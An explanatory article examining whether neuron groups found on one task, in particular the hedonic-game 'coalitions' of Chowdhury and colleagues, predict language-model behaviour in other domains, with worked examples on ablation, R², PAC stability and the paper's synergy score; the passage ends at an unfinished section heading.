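# Do neuron groups found on one task predict a language model's behaviour in other domains?

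## What does it mean for a neuron group to predict behaviour in another domain?

A large language model computes its output using hundreds of thousands of small numerical units called neurons. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such models work inside, often use one body of data to identify a group of neurons, perhaps a dozen or a few hundred, and attribute some part of the model's behaviour to that group. Whether the finding holds on other data depends on what exactly was found. *Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2026) describes its groups as "functionally important, interpretable, and predictive across domains", and each part of that description needs its own test. A domain here means a population of inputs, such as web searches or biomedical questions. A task is what the model has to compute on them, such as a score for how relevant a passage is.

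The question matters for the safety uses of this research, which include knowledge editing, steering and monitoring, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A monitor might read a group's activity and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. An edit might change the group's weights so that the model stops giving a particular answer. Engineers build both using examples they have examined, then run them on user inputs, most of which nobody has examined. If a group found on web searches behaves differently on medical questions, the monitor may miss what it should catch, or the edit may damage unrelated answers.

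### Neurons in a gated MLP block

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, or list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running sum that later layers take as input.

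Many recent models use a gated MLP. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed a version known as SwiGLU, and the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families adopted it, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. For an incoming vector *h* the block computes

$$g = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,h), \qquad h' = W_{\text{down}}\,g$$

The three matrices *W* hold the weights learned in training. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that sends large negative numbers to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the gate can let an entry through or shut it off. The vector *g* is longer than *h*. Each entry of *g* is a neuron, and its value on a given input is the neuron's activation. Multiplying by *W*<sub>down</sub> scales each neuron's fixed output vector by its activation and adds up the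 results, so a neuron with zero activation contributes nothing at that position.

Some earlier work used the entries of the output *h′* as its units instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two choices on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and needed about 100 times fewer units with *g*. They hypothesise that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each entry of *g* separately, which encourages features to line up with single entries. The five small models that Li and Subramani (2026) studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have two to four billion parameters, and each contains between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in this sense.

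### Removing and replacing activations

To test whether a group affects the model's output, researchers change the group's activations while the model runs. Ablation removes the group's contribution. Zero ablation sets each activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some dataset, and resample ablation sets it to the neuron's value on another, randomly chosen input. If the group comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on one task, researchers can also reset the neurons' weights to their values before fine-tuning, as Chowdhury and colleagues did. This removes only what fine-tuning added.

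These procedures can give different results for the same neurons. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that zero ablation typically puts the network in a state it does not reach in normal use. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to ordinary activity and are more selective. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete the information that varies across the chosen dataset and preserve whatever is constant across it. The choice of dataset therefore matters a good deal for questions about domains. For example, a signal that marks the input as a web search survives the ablation if the average comes from web searches alone, but not if it comes from a mixture of searches and medical abstracts.

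Patching replaces a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Some of its activations on this prompt are replaced with those from "The Louvre is in". If the model becomes more likely to answer "Paris", the patched activations carry information about the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would instead test for information about the prompt's language. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result applies to the distribution of prompts tested and doesn't establish how the model behaves outside it. Even within that distribution, conclusions can differ depending on the metric and how the prompt is corrupted (Zhang and Nanda, 2023, *Towards Best Practices of Activation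 Patching in Language Models*).

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that its discoverers claim carries out a task. Researchers usually test this claim by measuring faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness is 0 for the fully ablated model and 1 for the intact model. Suppose the right answer scores higher than the wrong one by 5 in the intact model, by 1 in the fully ablated model, and by 4 with the circuit alone. The circuit's faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.75.

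Faithfulness shows that a circuit can perform the task. To test whether the intact model depends on the circuit, one ablates it and keeps the rest, but backup components can hide that dependence. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, where certain attention heads supply the name that completes a sentence and other heads take over if those fail. Patching the primary heads had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. Also holding downstream components at their normal values, so that they could not compensate, raised the effect to 1.16 for the primary heads and lowered it to 0.60 for the backups. An ablation that changes little is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a group.

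### Mattering, being interpretable and being predictive

A neuron group matters if ablating it changes the model's output. It is interpretable if its activation follows a quantity that a human can name, and predictive if its activation forecasts the output. These properties often occur together and are easy to confuse, but a group can have some without the others. The following example uses three neurons from a hypothetical model that scores the relevance of passages to a search query, and compares them on four passages.

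| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Passage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant neuron | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Length neuron | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Echo neuron | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Relevance score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The constant neuron's activation is always 3, and the model adds it directly to the score. Setting it to zero lowers every score by 3, but because the activation never changes, it can't track any property of the text or predict which passages will score higher. The length neuron's activation is the passage's word count divided by ten, so it is clear what the neuron tracks, but no later layer uses it, and length is unrelated to the score on these passages. The echo neuron's activation rises with the score because it receives a mix of the same signals that other neurons pass on to the output. Nothing later in the model uses the echo neuron's own output, and nobody has identified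 a property of the text that its activation matches.

Something very like the constant neuron turns up in a real model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons. Zeroing them cut the answer margin, the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong option, by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. That would normally pass for a discovery. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly moved either. The activations had a median size of 2.53 and strayed from their own averages by a median of 0.12. The group matters, and on these questions it shows no sign of carrying anything about the particular capital. (Yavuz fitted no readout, and a regression could in principle magnify even small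 differences, so the experiment does not prove that the group predicts nothing. It does indicate that those differences are not what drives the answer.)

The nearest evidence for the echo neuron comes from features rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that tells true statements from false ones, and looked for the features most aligned with it in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Some features had a heavy weight in the probe, but the model's answer was not especially sensitive to them. Ablating these flipped 6% of the model's True/False answers. Ablating sets of features that ranked high on both counts flipped up to 27%, and ablating random features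 flipped 1%. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a clearer separation between a probe's score and the model's predictions in Llama-3.2-1B. Ablating the features exclusive to a probe's circuit changed none of the model's top predictions, although in most cases it moved the probe's score.

Prediction and use may still be related. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features by how active they were as well as how closely they aligned with the probe, the flip rate rose from 6.1% to 17.6%. A group that predicts behaviour is a reasonable candidate for one the model uses, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

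A label that fits a neuron in one domain may not fit it in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a unit in the final layer of BERT, an early transformer. The unit seemed to encode one simple concept on the first dataset and different concepts on the second and third, although the model had not changed. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes part of the problem to looking only at the top sentences, which leaves out how the unit responds to everything else.

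### Correlation and R²

Studies of prediction report results as correlations or R², and the difference matters when the data change. The Pearson correlation between two quantities runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely they follow a straight line, regardless of the line's steepness or intercept. The echo neuron and the relevance score have a correlation of 0.99.

R² measures the accuracy of predictions by comparing their squared errors with those from guessing the average score every time. An R² of 1 means no error, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means worse. The best straight-line fit for the echo neuron is "score = 3 + activation", which predicts 4.1, 4.8, 6.2 and 6.9 for the four passages, with an R² of 0.98. For a fitted line with one input, R² on the data used for the fit equals the squared correlation, so researchers often use the same symbol for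 both measures. Chowdhury and colleagues, for instance, use it for a squared correlation when they test interpretability and for the score of a regression when they test prediction.

On new data, a neuron can still correlate almost perfectly with the scores while the old readout predicts them badly. Suppose we give the model biomedical questions, where the constant neuron sits at 0 instead of 3 and nothing else changes. The four scores are now 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the echo neuron still correlates with them at 0.99. But the old readout still predicts 4.1, 4.8, 6.2 and 6.9. Its R² is −6.2, which is far worse than predicting the mean score every time.

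### Four kinds of transfer and three ways to test them

"Transfer" can mean several things. The most modest is transfer to new inputs of the same kind, such as rephrasings of a question or further questions from the same list. Yavuz tried both with the capital-city neurons. Transfer to a new domain keeps the task but changes the population of inputs, as when a relevance model built on web searches is applied to biomedical questions. The difference is a matter of degree, but a claim to predict behaviour "across domains" needs more than success on held-out questions from the original list.

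Moving to a new task changes what the model has to compute. Li and Subramani, for example, ablate neurons found on addition and measure the damage to performance on multiple-choice science questions. Moving to a new model is a different kind of change, because neuron positions correspond only between models that descend from a common base. The strongest neuron in Yavuz's capital-city group was number 692 in layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B, and the neuron at the same position in a Llama model has no special relation to it. When models are trained separately, researchers can reuse the search procedure, which may find a group with a similar role, but they have to run it again on the new model.

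For moves within one model, there are three ways to test whether a group transfers.

A **frozen readout** is a regression from the group's activations to the output, fitted on the discovery data and then applied to the new domain with its coefficients unchanged. This tests the kind of prediction a deployed monitor would need. Refitting the regression on the new domain is a weaker test because it shows only whether the activations still carry the information in some form. For the echo neuron, refitting would raise R² from −6.2 back to 0.98. A trained readout may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the group. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can do well by memorising which words go with which label, and that researchers therefore introduced control tasks with random labels.

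A **frozen intervention** ablates or patches the same neurons on the new inputs and measures the change in output, which tests whether the group still matters. Zeroing the constant neuron lowers every score by 3 on web searches but has no effect on biomedical questions, so its effect fails to transfer. The same change made the echo neuron's readout fail even though the echo neuron itself behaved exactly as before, which shows that a readout can fail because of a change elsewhere in the network.

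A **fresh search** runs the discovery method again on the new data and compares the resulting group with the original, often using the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in either. A search by zero ablation would correctly return the constant neuron on web searches and omit it on biomedical questions. But the search method itself can also cause low overlap. If two neurons did the same job equally well, a method that kept only one might return a different one each time, even on the same data. The comparison therefore means little until someone has repeated the search on the same data to check how often this happens.

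## How does the hedonic-games method form its neuron groups?

Chowdhury and colleagues take their search method from game theory. A hedonic game is a model of individuals who sort themselves into groups, where each individual cares only about who else is in its own group. Here the players are the neurons of one MLP layer, and the resulting groups are called coalitions. The method computes a number for each neuron and each group it might join, and treats that number as the neuron's preference. They defend the analogy by pointing out that training preserves changes that reduce the model's error. Many neurons are useful only in combination, they argue, so neurons that work together should survive training together.

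### Fine-tuning with LoRA

The search starts from a model that has learned one narrow task. Chowdhury and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B on pairs of queries and passages from MS MARCO, a collection of real web searches. The three tasks were to predict what fraction of the query's words occur in the passage, to predict how often those words occur relative to the passage's length, and to score how relevant the passage is. Each task's output is a single number, which makes a neuron's contribution easier to define.

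The training method was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction to it:

$$\tilde W = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,A B^{\top}$$

The matrices *A* and *B* have only *r* columns each, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Chowdhury and colleagues set *r* to 8, so for a matrix with 14,000 rows and 4,000 columns, *A* and *B* together would have 144,000 entries, compared with 56 million in the full matrix. They applied LoRA only to the MLP blocks of layers 7 to 14, where most of the activity related to these tasks had appeared in earlier experiments.

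LoRA's corrections are spread across so many neurons that inspecting them reveals little structure, so the method looks for groups. Because LoRA keeps the original weights, Chowdhury and colleagues can ablate neurons by resetting them to their state before fine-tuning. The coalitions are therefore meant to explain only what fine-tuning added to the model's behaviour when it reads a passage.

### Two ways to score a pair of neurons

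The method needs a score φ for every pair of neurons in a layer, and Chowdhury and colleagues tried two. Orthogonal co-activation (OCA) is high when two neurons are active on the same inputs but write different things into the running sum:

$$\phi_{\text{OCA}}(i,j)=\bigl(1-|\cos(W_i,W_j)|\bigr)\,\rho(a_i,a_j)$$

Here *W<sub>i</sub>* is neuron *i*'s output vector, *a<sub>i</sub>* is its activation, and ρ is the Pearson correlation. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If two neurons' activations correlate at 0.8 and their output vectors have a cosine of 0.25, the score is (1 − 0.25) × 0.8, or 0.6. If the output vectors are parallel, the score is 0.

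OCA does not use interventions or the model's output. Two neurons that both track passage length could score highly even if no later layer used either of them. The cosine term may also have little effect on the score, because random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so for most pairs OCA is probably close to plain correlation.

Pairwise ablation synergy (PAS) does use the output. Chowdhury and colleagues copy the model's final scoring head, which turns the last layer's vector into a relevance score, and apply it directly after the layer they are studying. They call the result the layer-local logit, or ℓ. Let ℓ<sub>−i</sub> be this layer-local score after resetting neuron *i* to its state before fine-tuning, and ℓ<sub>−ij</sub> the score after resetting both neurons. In the ICLR version of the paper, PAS is the average over inputs of

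$$\Delta_{ij}=\ell-\ell_{-i}-\ell_{-j}+\ell_{-ij}$$

A layer with 14,000 neurons has about 98 million pairs, far too many to ablate one by one. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore approximate PAS with a second derivative, which measures how much the effect of changing one activation depends on the other. They multiply this derivative by how much fine-tuning changed each of the two activations.

### From pair scores to coalitions

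A neuron's utility in a group depends only on its best partners there. For neuron *i* in group *S*, the choice set Ch(*i*, *S*) contains the three other members with the highest pair scores, and the utility is their average:

$$u_i(S)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\in \mathrm{Ch}(i,S)}\phi_{ij}$$

The method looks for a stable partition, where each neuron belongs to exactly one coalition. A group blocks a partition if every member would have a strictly higher utility in that group than in its assigned coalition. A partition that no group blocks is core-stable. Checking this directly is infeasible in a large game, because each of *n* players has 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> groups it could join. Sliwinski and Zick (2017), in *Learning Hedonic Games*, proposed a weaker requirement called PAC ("probably approximately correct") stability, which requires only that a randomly drawn group is unlikely to block the partition.

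Chowdhury and colleagues search for such a partition with an algorithm called PAC Top-Cover:

1. Draw a large number of candidate groups, each with two to ten neurons.
2. For each neuron, find the candidate group that gives it the highest utility. Draw an arrow from the neuron to each of its chosen partners in that group.
3. Look for a set of neurons in which the arrows lead from any member to any other, directly or through other members, and no arrow leads out. Graph theorists call this a sink strongly connected component. If there are several, take the smallest.
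4. Record that set as a coalition, remove its neurons, and repeat with the rest until none remain.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has five neurons with the following pair scores, and that the method selects up to two partners for each neuron instead of three.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 8 | – | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 7 | – | 3 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 4 |
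| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | – |

The sampler draws the groups ABC, CDE, ADE and BD. Each neuron's utility in a group is the average score of its chosen partners in that group.

| Neuron | Utility in each sampled group | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| A | ABC: 7; ADE: 0.5 | B, C |
| B | ABC: 7.5; BD: 2 | A, C |
| C | ABC: 6.5; CDE: 2 | A, B |
| D | CDE: 3.5; ADE: 2.5; BD: 2 | C, E |
| E | CDE: 2.5; ADE: 2 | C, D |

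The arrows from A, B and C all stay among those three neurons, so {A, B, C} becomes the first coalition. D and E also point to each other, but both have an arrow to C, so they don't form a closed set yet. After the method removes {A, B, C}, the only group left to sample is {D, E}, which becomes the second and last coalition.

This partition is not core-stable. As a pair, A and B would each have a utility of 8, compared with 7 and 7.5 in their current coalition, so the pair blocks the partition. The algorithm missed this pair because the sampler never drew it. One extra sample can change a neuron's partners. If the sampler had drawn AB, A and B would have pointed only to each other and left as a pair, and C could have ended up in a coalition with D and E.

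The example also depends on the divisor used to calculate utility, which differs within the paper. In the main text, Chowdhury and colleagues divide by the full number of partners a neuron may choose. In the algorithm listing, they divide by the number actually present, as the example does. Under the main text's rule, A's utility in the pair AB would be 8/2, or 4, and the pair would not block anything. Their proof that the algorithm suits this game assumes that adding a member never lowers anyone's utility. That is true if the divisor is fixed, but not if it varies, since A's utility falls from 8 to 7 when C joins the pair. The proof therefore doesn't cover the algorithm as listed when groups of two or three neurons are among the candidates, though Chowdhury and colleagues don't discuss this.

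### What the stability guarantee covers

Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues (2023), in *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games*, give the formal definition. A partition π is ε-PAC stable under a distribution *D* over groups if

$$\Pr_{S\sim D}\,[\,S \text{ blocks } \pi\,]<\varepsilon$$

An algorithm with this guarantee must find such a partition with probability at least 1 − δ. Chowdhury and colleagues set both ε and δ to 0.1. In the five-neuron example, AB is the only pair or triple that blocks the partition. If the sampler draws pairs and triples equally often, it draws AB with probability 1/2 × 1/10, or 5%. The partition therefore meets the 10% requirement, although A and B would both be better off as a pair.

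The definition is relative to *D*, a distribution over groups of neurons, not over texts. It treats the pair scores as fixed numbers, which Chowdhury and colleagues estimated from the discovery data. If medical questions produced different pair scores, the same partition might no longer be stable, and this would not violate the guarantee. Stability also does not show whether a coalition's activity predicts the model's output. Errors in the estimated scores are a further problem, which game theorists study separately in work such as *Noise Robust Core-Stable Coalitions of Hedonic Games* (2021).

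It is also unclear which distribution the guarantee refers to, because the paper describes the sampler in three different ways. In the description of the method, the sampler picks a size at random and then a random group of that size. In the experiments, Chowdhury and colleagues drew 800,000 groups and kept the 80,000 with the highest utility. In an appendix, the probability of drawing a group is proportional to its average utility. The distribution matters because many high-utility groups could block a partition that few random groups block.

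In their September 2025 preprint, Chowdhury and colleagues also required a minimum number of samples per round, which grows with the square of the number of neurons. With their settings and 14,000 neurons, that is about 23 billion samples, ignoring an unknown constant factor. The ICLR version requires only that the number be polynomial in the size of the problem. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) gives a more favourable requirement, which grows only in proportion to the number of players, provided that none of the sampled groups blocks the final partition. By that standard, 800,000 samples could well be enough.

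Sampling may not have been necessary. Sliwinski and Zick designed their approach for games in which the players' preferences are unknown. But PAC Top-Cover, as Chowdhury and colleagues list it, receives the complete table of pair scores as an input, so it could take each neuron's three best partners directly from the table. If the sampler draws groups uniformly, 800,000 groups would bring a given neuron together with only about one in seven of the other neurons in its layer, and its strongest partner would usually not be among them. Chowdhury and colleagues average their results over three random seeds but do not report how much the coalitions' membership overlaps between seeds.

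More seriously, Chowdhury and colleagues claimed in the preprint that PAC Top-Cover works whenever a player's utility is the sum of its scores with all other members. According to Fioravanti and colleagues, Sliwinski and Zick had proved negative results for exactly this class of games. The ICLR version partly repairs the problem by dropping the argument and relying on the rule that only the best few partners count.

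### Does the synergy score measure cooperation?

Two neurons are synergistic if they contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions. Two simple cases show whether PAS measures this. In an AND pair, which is synergistic, the score is 1 if both neurons are intact and 0 otherwise. In an OR pair, which is redundant, the score is 1 if at least one neuron is intact, so each can back up the other.

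| | AND pair | OR pair |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both neurons intact | 1 | 1 |
| Score after removing either one | 0 | 1 |
| Score after removing both | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two single drops | 2 | 0 |
| Drop from joint removal | 1 | 1 |
| PAS, ICLR version | +1 | −1 |
| PAS, preprint version | −1 | +1 |

The ICLR formula gives the right sign for both pairs. However, Chowdhury and colleagues say a positive value means that joint ablation changes the score "more than additively", and for the AND pair it changes the score less than additively. Removing both neurons lowers the score by 1, while the single removals lower it by a total of 2, because once one neuron is gone, removing the other does no further damage.

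In the preprint, Chowdhury and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the expression. That version matches the verbal explanation, but it would make the method favour backup pairs over cooperating ones. Their measure for evaluating the finished coalitions had no minus sign in either version. If the code had followed the preprint literally, it would have selected the pairs that scored lowest on the evaluation, yet the reported PAS coalitions scored highest. The ICLR formula is therefore more likely to be the one they ran. This is an inference from the two texts. The code would be better evidence, and the paper links to a repository for it named hedonicNeurons.

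The preprint and the ICLR version also differ on how the evaluation removed neurons. The preprint describes setting activations to zero, and the ICLR version describes resetting weights to their values before fine-tuning. Yet all 90 synergy values are the same in both versions. Two different ablations would be unlikely to produce the same values to two decimal places every time, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

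Even with the ICLR sign, the formula misclassifies some cooperating pairs. Suppose two neurons can detect an irrelevant passage only together, and lower its score by 1 when they do. The score is −1 with both intact and 0 in every other case, so the formula gives −1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = −1. The pair cooperates just as the AND pair does, but PAS classifies it as redundant because its effect on the score is negative.

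### Neurons in one layer simply add up

A deeper difficulty follows from where PAS measures the score, directly after a block that only adds up its neurons' scaled output vectors. Let *r* be the running sum before the block, and let *w* and *b* be the weights and constant of the copied scoring head. The layer-local score is then

$$\ell = w\cdot\Bigl(r+\sum_k a_k W_k\Bigr)+b = w\cdot r+b+\sum_k a_k\,(w\cdot W_k)$$

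Each neuron contributes its own term to this sum. Resetting neuron *i* changes only its own term, because neurons in the same layer do not receive input from one another. The joint effect of resetting two neurons is therefore always the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the score is 5, and fine-tuning added 2 through one neuron and 1 through another. Resetting the first gives 3, resetting the second gives 4, and resetting both gives 2, so PAS is 5 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 0. PAS is 0 for every pair and every input, and the second derivative in the approximation is also 0.

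Chowdhury and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and it conflicts with their abstract, which describes coalitions as "groups whose joint ablation has non-additive effects". Two neurons can still form an AND pair in a real model, but only if a later step combines their outputs, and the layer-local score leaves out all later layers.

The reported synergy values are not zero, so the calculation must have included something that the formula omits. This could be normalisation. Transformers usually rescale the final vector to a standard size before the scoring head, and the copied head may have included this step. Neurons would then interact only because their outputs share the same divisor, which is very different from jointly computing a feature. Alternatively, the code may have measured the score at the end of the network. The interactions could then be real, but they would arise in later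 layers, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues intend to measure interactions at the point where the coalition forms.

Doubts about the selection score also apply to the explanation that PAS coalitions do well because their members cooperate. The coalitions could still matter or predict well regardless of how they were found, and the tests on TREC search data address that separately.

### Synergy and size of the coalitions

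Chowdhury and colleagues compared their coalitions with random groups and with two kinds of clustering, which group neurons with similar activations. They used two measures. Pairwise synergy is the average interaction between two members of a group. Ratio synergy is the sum of all interactions divided by the sum of the members' separate effects. For the AND pair above, both measures equal 1. The following averages, calculated from their published results, cover all three models and all three tasks.

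| Method | Pairwise synergy | Ratio synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| K-means clustering | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Hierarchical clustering | −0.11 | 0.42 |
| Coalitions from OCA | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Coalitions from PAS | 0.13 | 0.85 |

PAS coalitions scored highest in every comparison, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the evaluation uses the same interaction that PAS uses to select partners. The OCA result is better evidence because OCA never uses that interaction, but OCA's advantage in pairwise synergy is small.

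Chowdhury and colleagues report improvements of 0.29 in pairwise synergy and 0.49 in ratio synergy. In their conclusion, they describe these as margins over the strongest baseline, but according to their appendix they are margins over k-means, the weakest. Random groups are the strongest baseline on average, and the PAS margins over them are about 0.13 and 0.38. Random groups are also the fairer comparison because they are the same sizes as the coalitions. K-means produced clusters of 20 to 45 neurons, whereas many of the coalitions are pairs, and a pair selected for its strong interaction has no weaker interactions to lower its average.

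Both clustering methods show negative pairwise synergy but positive ratio synergy in all nine settings, which is puzzling. The two measures have the same sum of interactions in the numerator, so a single group can show this combination only if its members' separate effects add up to a negative number. Averaging over many groups could conceivably produce it, but Chowdhury and colleagues do not explain it.

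The coalitions vary widely in size. A typical layer has about 500 coalitions with more than one member, which together contain about 14,000 neurons. About 100 of these coalitions are pairs, and one has more than 150 members. Chowdhury and colleagues compare this distribution to word frequencies in a language, where a few words are very common and most are rare. The sampler draws groups of at most ten neurons, so most members of a typical coalition never appeared together in one sample but are linked by chains of arrows.

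### Following coalitions from layer to layer

If coalitions are units of computation, one might expect traces of them in the next layer. Chowdhury and colleagues estimated each coalition's influence on each coalition in that layer from the size of the connecting weights and the typical size of the signals passing through them. They matched coalitions across the two layers and calculated two fractions for each match: how much of the source's output goes to the target, and how much of the target's input comes from the source. The source coalition persists if both fractions are high and vanishes if both are low. It splits if it supplies most of the target's input but sends most of its own output elsewhere. It merges with others if it sends most of its output to the target but most of the target's input comes from elsewhere.

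Between 47% and 78% of coalitions vanished at the next layer, typically 60–75%. Between 17% and 51% split, at most 12% persisted, and almost none merged. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the later MLP blocks mainly filter and refine features. They call the analysis exploratory because a transformer's running sum carries each layer's output to all later layers, while the method compares each layer only with the next.

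"Vanish" is a strong word for this measurement, because a coalition can count as vanished even when its output reaches the whole next layer. If it influenced 500 coalitions in that layer equally, it would send only 0.2% of its output to each, far below the 10% threshold for a low fraction.

There is also reason to doubt that the layer-tracking results for the three models are independent. Each of the 84 percentages for Pythia lies within one percentage point of the midpoint between the corresponding values for Mistral and LLaMA. That would be a remarkable coincidence for a separately trained model, and the paper doesn't explain it. Until it is explained, the results are best treated as evidence from two models.

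### The MNIST experiment

For the ICLR version, Chowdhury and colleagues added an experiment on a small network without attention blocks that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST with 98.8% accuracy. Digits make it easy to see what a coalition responds to. For each coalition, they found the 128 images with the highest average activation and measured digit purity, the share of those images that show the most common digit.

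PAS coalitions had an average purity of 0.86, compared with 0.52 for hierarchical clusters and 0.18 for random groups. Ablating a single PAS coalition reduced accuracy by an average of 0.91 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for a hierarchical cluster and 0.18 for a random group. Some coalitions responded to a shape that several digits share, such as the loop in 0 and 8 or the top bar in 3 and 7.

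Two controls tested whether the search would find such groups in any network. In one layer, purity fell from 0.88 in the trained network to 0.20 in a network with random weights and 0.23 when the labels were shuffled. A separate measure of how well the images matched simple strokes fell from 0.42 to 0.17 and 0.19, respectively. The coalitions evidently reflect something the network learned from correctly labelled images and are not produced by the search alone.

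The units in this experiment are the 256 entries of the running sum after each block, not neurons in the sense used for the language models. The scoring head again acts directly on these entries, so without normalisation their synergy should also be zero. Chowdhury and colleagues used the same 10,000 test images to find and evaluate the coalitions, so the purity figures don't measure how the coalitions would respond to new digits or another style of handwriting.

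## Were the coalitions really tested in another domain?

In the MNIST experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues found and evaluated the coalitions on the same images. But for the language models, they found the coalitions on MS MARCO, kept them unchanged, and tested them on queries from the TREC Deep Learning track, an open evaluation of search systems run with the US standards institute NIST. Their claim that the coalitions are predictive across domains rests on these queries, which they call "OOD" (out of distribution).

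### Rerankers, tasks and scores

Search systems often work in two stages. A fast method picks a few hundred candidate passages, then a slower model, called a reranker, reads each passage together with the query and reorders them. The models that Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned on relevance are rerankers. Each takes a query and a passage as a single piece of text and outputs a score.

The other two tasks use the same input, but their targets come from counting words. Covered query term ratio (CQTR) is the share of the query's words that appear in the passage. Mean normalised term frequency (mean TF/L) is how often the query's words appear relative to the passage's length. For example, if the query is "iron deficiency symptoms" and a 50-word passage contains "iron" three times, "deficiency" twice and "symptoms" never, CQTR is 2/3. The query's words make up 5 of the passage's 50 words, so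 mean TF/L is 0.1 by the formula in the appendix, or about 0.03 if averaged over the three query words, as the main text describes. Both targets lie between 0 and 1.

For relevance, the measure of success is NDCG@10, which looks at the ten highest-ranked passages. If *rel<sub>i</sub>* is the grade that human assessors gave to the passage in position *i*, then

$$\mathrm{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{2^{rel_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

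Dividing this by its value for the best possible order gives NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1. For three passages with grades 3, 2 and 0, the best order gives 7 + 3/1.58, or 8.9. A reranker that swaps the first two gets 3 + 7/1.58, or 7.4, so its NDCG is 0.83. NDCG depends only on the order of the passages, so adding the same amount to every passage's score doesn't change it.

On the 2019 TREC queries, fine-tuning raised NDCG@10 from 0.18 to about 0.75 in all three models. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) reports 0.51 for BM25, a standard formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, and 0.76 for the best system entered that year. The systems did not all rank the same candidates, so the comparison is rough, but the fine-tuned models are clearly capable rerankers.

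### Ablation, alignment and prediction

Chowdhury and colleagues ran three tests on the TREC queries, one for each part of their claim. To test whether a coalition *C* matters, they reset its neurons to their state before fine-tuning and measured the loss of performance:

$$\Delta M(C)=M(\{\ell(x)\})-M(\{\ell_{-C}(x)\})$$

Here *M* is NDCG@10 for relevance and negated mean squared error for the two word-counting tasks, so a positive value always means performance got worse.

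To test whether a coalition is interpretable, they averaged its neurons' activations into one number, *a<sub>C</sub>*(*x*), and compared it with a list of standard retrieval features *f<sub>j</sub>*, such as BM25 and query coverage. The alignment score is the squared correlation with the best-matching feature:

$$R^2(C)=\max_j\,\mathrm{Corr}^2\bigl(a_C(x),f_j(x)\bigr)$$

To test prediction, the researchers used each coalition as one input to a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. They fitted the regression on MS MARCO and calculated its R² on TREC without refitting it (a frozen readout), which is the best feature of the design.

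The table gives the range of results across the tasks. For ablation and alignment, the range also covers the three models, while the prediction results are averages over the models.

| Method | Performance drop | Alignment R² | Prediction R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.00–0.02 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.08–0.12 |
| K-means clustering | 0.02–0.04 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.03–0.04 | 0.13–0.18 | 0.17–0.21 |
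| Coalitions from OCA | 0.06–0.10 | 0.38–0.49 | 0.33–0.38 |
| Coalitions from PAS | 0.10–0.17 | 0.55–0.67 | 0.42–0.47 |

PAS coalitions came first in every comparison and OCA coalitions second, with large gaps. But an R² of 0.47 still means typical errors are 73% as large as those from always guessing the average, so these readouts would be rather imprecise monitors.

### How TREC differs from MS MARCO

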